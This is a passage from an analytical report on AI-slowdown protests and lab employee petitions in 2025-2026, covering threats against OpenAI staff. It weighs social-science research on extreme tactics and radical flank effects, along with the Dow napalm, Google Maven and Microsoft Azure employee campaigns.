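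These explanations don't require the march as a cause, but they don't rule out a slower influence. According to Axios, skeptics, academics and opponents of data centers promoted the idea of a slowdown before the labs' own leaders took it up. Years of campaigning may have made the idea familiar to employees, who then turned to it when their own models alarmed them. Signatories might not have noticed this influence or thought it worth mentioning. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it.

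The petition's wording suggests that its authors wanted some distance from earlier campaigns. According to thezvi, they made it easier to sign by writing about "pacing" development rather than using older terms like "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". They also asked only for preparations, so that people who thought it too early to slow down could still agree. Part of the reason for choosing "pacing" is that it means something broader than pausing. But "pause" was also the word on protesters' signs and in the name of the best-known protest group. If the authors thought the word would put colleagues off, the protesters had made the petition slightly harder to write.

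Signing did not stop people from taking stronger action later. Jacob Coxon's name is on the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on July 28, six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic.

### Threats against OpenAI

The November 2025 lockdown came after Stop AI expelled its co-founder Sam Kirchner for assaulting another member. Members met with him later on the day of the assault. They said he accepted responsibility and that they did not think he was an immediate danger. On the morning of November 21, they found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty.

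Shortly before 11 a.m., police received a call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. WIRED reported that officers on the radio discussed an allegation that he might have bought weapons. According to Goldman, callers told police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI circulated three photographs of him to its staff. No attack took place, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

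Daniel Moreno-Gama, the 20-year-old suspect in the April 10, 2026 attack on Altman's home, belonged to neither PauseAI nor Stop AI but had been in contact with both. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server over two years. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call for violence, though in December he had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When members told him it would, he stopped posting.

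Both groups condemned the attack. Holly Elmore, who was flying to Washington to demonstrate and meet with members of Congress, said people had "really smeared" PauseAI US by connecting it with the suspect. She expected the public would eventually learn to tell peaceful activists from violent individuals. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about being linked to the attack, but she thought the attack made nonviolent organizing more important because organizing gave people something else to do.

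### Did the threats make employees less willing to listen?

There is no direct evidence that lab employees became more likely to avoid protesters after the lockdown. Goldman's article documents the activists' worries about association, but not the employees'. No lab employee has publicly said they stopped talking to protesters after the lockdown. Employees were also avoiding protesters' eyes in London two months before it, so avoidance in 2026 does not show that anything had changed.

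An employee would still have had good reason to keep away. Stop AI took part in the Stop the AI Race march of March 2026, four months after an internal message to OpenAI's staff named the group in connection with a threat to hurt them. An OpenAI employee who joined the march because she liked the idea of a conditional pause could have ended up walking beside Stop AI's members. News reports could make the problem worse. WIRED's story about the threat also described the chained doors, the subpoena served on Altman and demonstrations by three different groups, including the law-abiding PauseAI. The story was accurate, but a hurried reader could have mistaken the groups for one movement.

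The threats do not seem to have silenced employees about the danger of AI itself. Three and a half months after the attack on Altman's home, about 350 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, by Andrew Trask's count in thezvi. Some of them had probably been in the building during the lockdown. They evidently did not think that calling for slower development put them on the side of the man who had threatened them. But by then OpenAI supported the request too, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they would have signed something written by protesters.

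Some critics blame talk of extinction for the violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young people even if it doesn't call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such attacks on the mere existence of protest groups. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can itself breed resentment.

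Weiss-Blatt's argument could cause trouble for employees as well as activists. Gao wrote in his petition comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", which a protester might also say. If managers came to see such language as dangerous, they would have a new reason to discourage it at work, though none is known to have done so.

### What helped, and what got in the way

Outside allies have the strongest record of helping. People with no ties to an AI company organized the joint letter in February. Protect Democracy gave employees a lawful and respectable way to support Anthropic in public, and legal experts improved Turner's contract proposal. Each supplied something employees would have struggled to produce themselves, such as a neutral place to collect signatures or a ready-made brief, and none needed a crowd to do it. But famous allies can disappoint, as Turner found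 in Paris, and he lost time waiting for them.

Public attention probably helped at OpenAI, where managers wanted to calm people outside the company. Anthropic's refusal and the boycott drew most of that attention, and the rally added only a little. Turner avoided attention and never spoke to journalists during his campaign, even off the record, because he wanted to change Google from inside and to treat people like Dean fairly. The New York Times still reported on his petition.

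The idea that protesters make moderate employees seem more reasonable has the least support from these events. In principle, a manager who hears chants of "Quit your job!" outside may be more receptive to a petition from her own staff. Researchers have looked for this radical flank effect in other movements. In these episodes, nobody has described using the protesters this way or making a concession because of the contrast.

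Turner's experience also suggests that organizers can moderate their demands too much. Many signers of the petition to Dean opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone, but they asked only for protection for Americans, hoping to improve their chances. Turner came to regret this because they had given up part of what they wanted before negotiations began.

Employees worry about looking disloyal. Turner recruited in private, and many people signed Pacing the Frontier anonymously even though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI's firings that autumn gave staff another reason for caution, since Tomek Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. Talking to METR about an official investigation is very different from talking to a protester, but an employee who has seen a colleague lose his job over contact with outsiders may avoid both. Employers created this fear, but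 protesters can make it worse when they treat employees as potential defectors, because a manager may then wonder whether anyone who repeats their arguments is about to leave.

Whether accusations harden employees is mostly guesswork. One reader of the online appeal to lab staff found its tone irritating, which is some evidence, but it doesn't show that a whole workforce would turn defensive. Criticism may also discourage employees from taking a first public step. Turner credits Dean as the only Google executive who acted publicly in support of Anthropic, but also argues at length that Dean should have done more and should now leave. Turner says he focuses on people with stated ethical commitments, including Hassabis, and it is fair to hold people to a pledge they signed. But a senior researcher who reads his account while deciding whether to sign the next brief may conclude that it is safer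 not to take a public stand at all.

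## What studies of other protest movements show

Research on extreme tactics and the radical flank effect is about other movements. In most of the studies, members of the public answered questions about climate or animal rights protests, and none of the studies below concerns AI.

### Extreme tactics and public support

Matthew Feinberg, a social psychologist, was crossing the Berkeley campus when protesters blocked his way. He supported their cause but found it hard to sympathize with them afterwards, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. He and two colleagues then ran six experiments to test whether other people react the same way, in which Americans recruited online read about protests of varying severity (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020, *The activist's dilemma*). The researchers called a protest extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both,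 so a nonviolent protest that blocked a highway could count as extreme.

Participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five of the six experiments, they also supported its central cause less. The researchers argue that this happened because people judged the tactics immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters and so identified with them less.

Agreeing with a cause did little to keep people from thinking less of protesters who used extreme tactics. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* reports that conservatives thought less of an anti-abortion movement after reading that its members had blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals reacted similarly to protesters who stopped carloads of Donald Trump's supporters from reaching a campaign event. Feinberg told Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions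 reduce popular support*, that extreme anti-Trump protests made people more willing to support Trump. The six experiments had 3,399 participants in total.

In a pilot survey of 121 activists, 114 were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics. The activists believed that such tactics would win popular support.

One objection is that the experiments leave out publicity. Every participant read about a protest, but in real life millions of people may hear about a blockade and almost nobody about a quiet rally. *Feinberg et al., 2020*, a page of notes on the study, attributes this criticism to James Ozden, a researcher on protest movements. The experiments do omit this difference, but publicity helps only if hearing about a blockade makes people more supportive than hearing nothing would. If it makes them less supportive, a larger audience means more lost support.

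*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, describes a French experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people. It tested reactions to four protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation and damage to infrastructure. Compared with the control group, people who read about the extreme protests were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These drops were larger for more extreme protests.

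Other studies find that disruptive protests turn people against the activists but not against their cause or the wider movement. In *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens gave people in Germany different versions of one news story. In one version, climate protesters demonstrated in a park beside the transport ministry, and in another they blocked the adjacent street. Respondents judged the blockade more harshly, but their support for the protesters' demands did not change significantly. Because the place and the cause stayed the same, this isolates the effect of the obstruction better than comparing a march with a sit-in. The sample was weaker than the design, since the researchers recruited about 1,700 volunteers through social media and a mailing list, and two-thirds were men. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a similar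 result among 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. They turned against activists who blockaded and defaced property, but not against the wider climate movement.

Hunger strikes may be an exception to the general dislike of confrontation. Joly and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people thought better of rebel groups after reading that they had used hunger strikes or demonstrations, while blockades and sit-ins made no significant difference. This is modest evidence against Mikhail Samin's view that the hunger strikes of September 2025 would marginalize the strikers' opinions. But the people in the study may have been comparing hunger strikes with the violence they expected from rebel groups, and nobody would have expected violence from a striker like Guido Reichstadter.

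### The radical flank effect

A movement's extremists can affect how people see its moderates. People may find the moderates reasonable by comparison, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. Or they may assume the two groups are much the same, which is a negative radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments that found this effect. Participants read about one group whose goals and tactics varied at random, then about a moderate group whose description never changed. In the first experiment, with 1,116 people, the groups campaigned for animals. The radical version of the first group blocked entry to meat producers' offices and poured blood on delivery trucks, and some of its members advocated violence. In the second experiment, with 1,656 people, the groups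 campaigned on climate change, and the radical version damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

People who had first read about radical tactics supported the moderate group more, at 5.25 against 5.01 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 73 against 69 on a 100-point scale in the second. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each half of the second experiment, the one who had read about the stone-throwers would support the moderates more about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

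The radicals paid for this themselves. In the first experiment, their tactics cost them 0.95 points of support, four times what the moderates gained.

Radical goals, as opposed to radical tactics, did not significantly raise support for the moderates in either experiment. This matters for AI because Stop AI has both. The average scores for the moderate group show how the two combined:

| Experiment | First group's goals | Moderates' support if first group was peaceful | If first group used radical tactics | Gain |
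|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | Moderate | 4.90 | 5.32 | 0.42 |
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | Radical | 5.12 | 5.17 | 0.05 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | Moderate | 68.4 | 73.5 | 5.1 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | Radical | 70.2 | 72.8 | 2.6 |

In both experiments, the moderates gained less when the radicals' goals were extreme too. The difference was not statistically significant in either experiment and may be due to chance, but it gives PauseAI no reason to expect much help from Stop AI.

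These results are compatible with those of 2020, and two researchers worked on both papers. The earlier experiments measured opinions of the movement that used extreme tactics, while the later ones measured opinions of a different group that had not used them. A blockade can make people dislike the blockaders and feel slightly warmer towards a separate group that holds a lawful rally. The studies do differ on support for the cause itself, which fell in most of the 2020 experiments but not in 2022. Participants in 2022 had a peaceful group to sympathize with, which may have kept some of them from turning against the cause.

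Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favored the positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily see the contrast. People might have blamed the moderates too if more time had passed between the two descriptions, or if opponents had insisted that the two were a single group.

### Just Stop Oil on the motorway

From November 7 to 11, 2022, members of the British climate group Just Stop Oil stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, knew the dates in advance. It surveyed a representative sample of British adults just before the campaign and again afterwards, and 1,415 people answered both surveys. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues,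 2024), later published in a scientific journal, reports the research.

The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth.

Only part of that increase can be due to the protests, even on the researchers' own figures. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on their scale, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth:

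0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02.

Average support rose by 0.06 points, so greater awareness accounts for roughly a third of the rise. The United Nations climate conference, COP27, opened the day before the blockades began and could explain much of the rest. It might also explain some of that third, since people who started following climate news that week would have heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, whereas general interest in the climate would be expected to go along with both. That is a fair point, but a survey without a control group cannot settle the question.

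Support for climate policies tended to fall slightly as awareness of Just Stop Oil grew, but this could easily have been due to chance. There were weak signs that people who already disliked environmental groups moved further away while sympathizers moved closer.

### Attempts to find the effect again

The French experiment also tested for a radical flank effect and found no evidence of one. It had 8,001 participants, many more than either American experiment.

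Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated an experiment about two student groups protesting over meat at university events. The original study found that a violent group raised support for a peaceful one by half a standard deviation. Kane found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, but he had only 127 participants, so his margin of error was about 0.35 in either direction. His result casts doubt on an effect as large as the original's but is compatible with one as small as Simpson's, which would take about 1,600 people to detect reliably.

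Chamberlain and Madsen's review of this research, summarized in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, concludes that radicals can help or harm moderates and that harm is more likely when violence is involved. Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics* reports Social Change Lab's finding that disruptive protests at the Grand National, a British horse race, worsened public attitudes towards animals in the short term, but that attitudes had improved six months later. Most experiments ask for people's opinions minutes after they read a story, so they may exaggerate how long the annoyance lasts.

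Survey results are less favorable to protesters when people are asked directly how protests affect their views. The University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* reports an American survey in which 46 percent said that disruptive but nonviolent climate protests lowered their support for action on climate change, 40 percent said they made no difference, and 13 percent said they raised it. Even among Democrats, more reported a decrease than an increase. But people are poor judges of what changes their minds, and some may have been expressing dislike of the protesters.

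### Why lab employees are a different audience

All these studies measured the opinions of people with little at stake, so their results may not apply to an OpenAI engineer walking past a blockade.

In Simpson's climate experiment, participants who read about activists throwing stones at employees' cars felt warmer towards a peaceful group with the same goals. The employees in those cars might not have reacted that way, and an engineer at an AI lab is in a similar position because she is one of the people the protesters accuse. The researchers think the effect occurs because people identify with whoever seems reasonable and similar to themselves. An engineer already has colleagues to identify with, and a protester who calls their work murderous gives her a reason to defend them.

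An AI lab employee earns her living from the company, so she may act no differently even if her opinion changes. Participants in Simpson's study said they were more willing to sign a petition or attend an event for the moderate group, but resigning is a much bigger step.

A lab researcher's knowledge of AI could weaken or strengthen the effect of disruptive protest on her. The public often learns about a group's demands from news of its tactics, but a researcher who has thought about extinction for years already knows about the issue, so publicity, the main benefit of disruption, matters less for her. However, she may also know the difference between Stop AI and PauseAI, which would make a contrast between them easier to see.

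The three disputes below show how managers respond to their own staff, which surveys of the public do not. They are famous cases and not a representative sample, since many campaigns that achieved nothing never became well known.

### Dow Chemical and napalm, 1966 to 1969

Dow Chemical made napalm, a jellied fuel for incendiary bombs, for the American military during the Vietnam War. From the autumn of 1966, students protested when Dow's recruiters came to campuses to hold interviews. The protesters wanted Dow to stop making napalm and universities to stop hosting the company. In October 1967, students at the University of Wisconsin packed a building to block Dow's interviews, and police cleared them out with clubs, injuring dozens. A week later, students at Harvard kept a Dow recruiter in a room for several hours.

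This appeal was directed at people who had not yet taken a job and would give up little by interviewing elsewhere. Dow's own employees do not seem to have staged a comparable revolt or resigned in large numbers.

The protests did hurt recruitment, by management's own account. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled on whether Dow could refuse to put a shareholder group's proposal to limit napalm sales to a vote. According to the court, Dow's managers said that napalm brought in little profit and had harmed public relations and recruitment, but that they kept making it because they thought this was morally and politically right. They may have exaggerated the harm, since they had an incentive to present themselves as patriots who made sacrifices.

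Dow stopped making napalm for the military in 1969, when another company won the contract with a lower bid and supplied it instead. Dow did not present this as a concession to the protesters. Managers who were tired of the protests could have bid high on purpose, but outsiders can't tell that apart from losing on price.

### Google and Project Maven, 2018

In March 2018, the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone footage for Project Maven. Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. More than 4,000 signed, about 5 percent of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Around a dozen employees resigned. Google is not known to have dismissed anyone for signing.

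On June 1, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later, Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms but allowed other military work. In October, Google dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and also that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

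This is the clearest case of employees changing a company's decision. They had specific demands, and the company met much of the main one within three months, when no blockade or boycott was under way. They did have some outside help from hundreds of academics, who signed a letter supporting them, and from heavy press coverage. Leaked emails showed that Google's managers had worried about such coverage before the story broke.

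Google also had little revenue at stake. According to leaked emails, the work might eventually have brought in $250 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue of about $137 billion. Few employees resigned, but Google was competing fiercely for AI researchers, and managers could not know how many more would leave.

The change did not stop Project Maven, which continued with other contractors, including Palantir. Google deleted its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and in 2026 it signed the classified contract over which Alexander Turner resigned. Managers could revoke the policy the employees had won, and by the time they did, the industry was far more interested in military work.

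### Microsoft and the Israeli military, 2024 to 2025

Microsoft employees started a campaign called No Azure for Apartheid in 2024. It asked the company to end its Azure cloud computing contracts with the Israeli military and government and to disclose its ties to them. Current and former employees took part alongside outsiders, which makes it the closest of the three cases to what protesters at AI labs might hope for.

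Microsoft dismissed two of the organizers in October 2024 after they held a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters. In April 2025, two engineers interrupted the company's fiftieth anniversary celebrations. Microsoft fired one and told the other, who had already given notice, to leave at once. It dismissed another employee after he interrupted a speech by the chief executive in May. That month the company said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

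On August 6, The Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a new review. Later in August, protesters set up a camp at its headquarters, where police arrested 18 people. Some protesters then occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The company fired four more employees, saying they had broken its rules.

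On September 25, Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. The company's terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued, so the company met only a small part of the campaign's demand.

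The timing suggests that the article mattered more than the protests. The campaign had gone on for over a year without any such change, and Microsoft acted 50 days after the article appeared. But the campaign had made the contracts a public controversy, which gave the company more reason to take the article seriously. Investors were also asking questions. The Guardian relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company. These insiders gave it evidence that a customer was breaking Microsoft's own rules, which the campaign had lacked. They neither resigned nor argued openly with their managers, and they may have had nothing to do with the protesters.

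### What carries over to frontier labs

Lab employees probably share the public's dislike of blockades. That dislike appeared in several countries, and in the American experiments even people who agreed with the protesters' politics reacted badly. Employees have an extra reason for resentment because the blockade is at their own workplace. An engineer who fears that AI will cause human extinction may therefore think worse of Stop AI for chaining OpenAI's entrance, but the protest is unlikely to change her estimate of the danger.

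The positive radical flank effect is a much weaker guide. Where researchers found it, it was small, and it did not appear in the largest experiment. It also depends on people seeing radicals and moderates as separate groups. A manager who receives a petition a week after a blockade may not distinguish between them, and managers who want to reject the petition have a reason not to. The threats against OpenAI's staff make this confusion more dangerous for moderates, given the review's conclusion about violence.

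The company cases give employees more reason for optimism than they give protesters, but the concessions were small. Napalm was a small part of Dow's business. Google gave up one contract, and Microsoft cut off some services to one customer. For OpenAI or Anthropic, developing frontier models is the business itself, so asking them to stop resembles asking Dow to give up chemicals. The precedents apply better to narrower requests, such as refusing a particular military contract or publishing safety information on time. Stop the AI Race's conditional pause falls somewhere between those requests and a demand to stop entirely.

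Another company took over the work in the first two cases, and The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 planned to move its data to Amazon. This supports the lab employees who say that a rival would continue the work if their company stopped. That objection is weaker for someone who only wants her employer to have no part in the work.

Dow's experience is also a reason to expect less from campaigns aimed at recruits. Students could hurt its hiring because they had many other employers to choose from, but the company still did not give in. Losing a few exceptional researchers would hurt a frontier lab more than losing some chemistry graduates hurt Dow, but a protest outside the office is an inefficient way to find those researchers.
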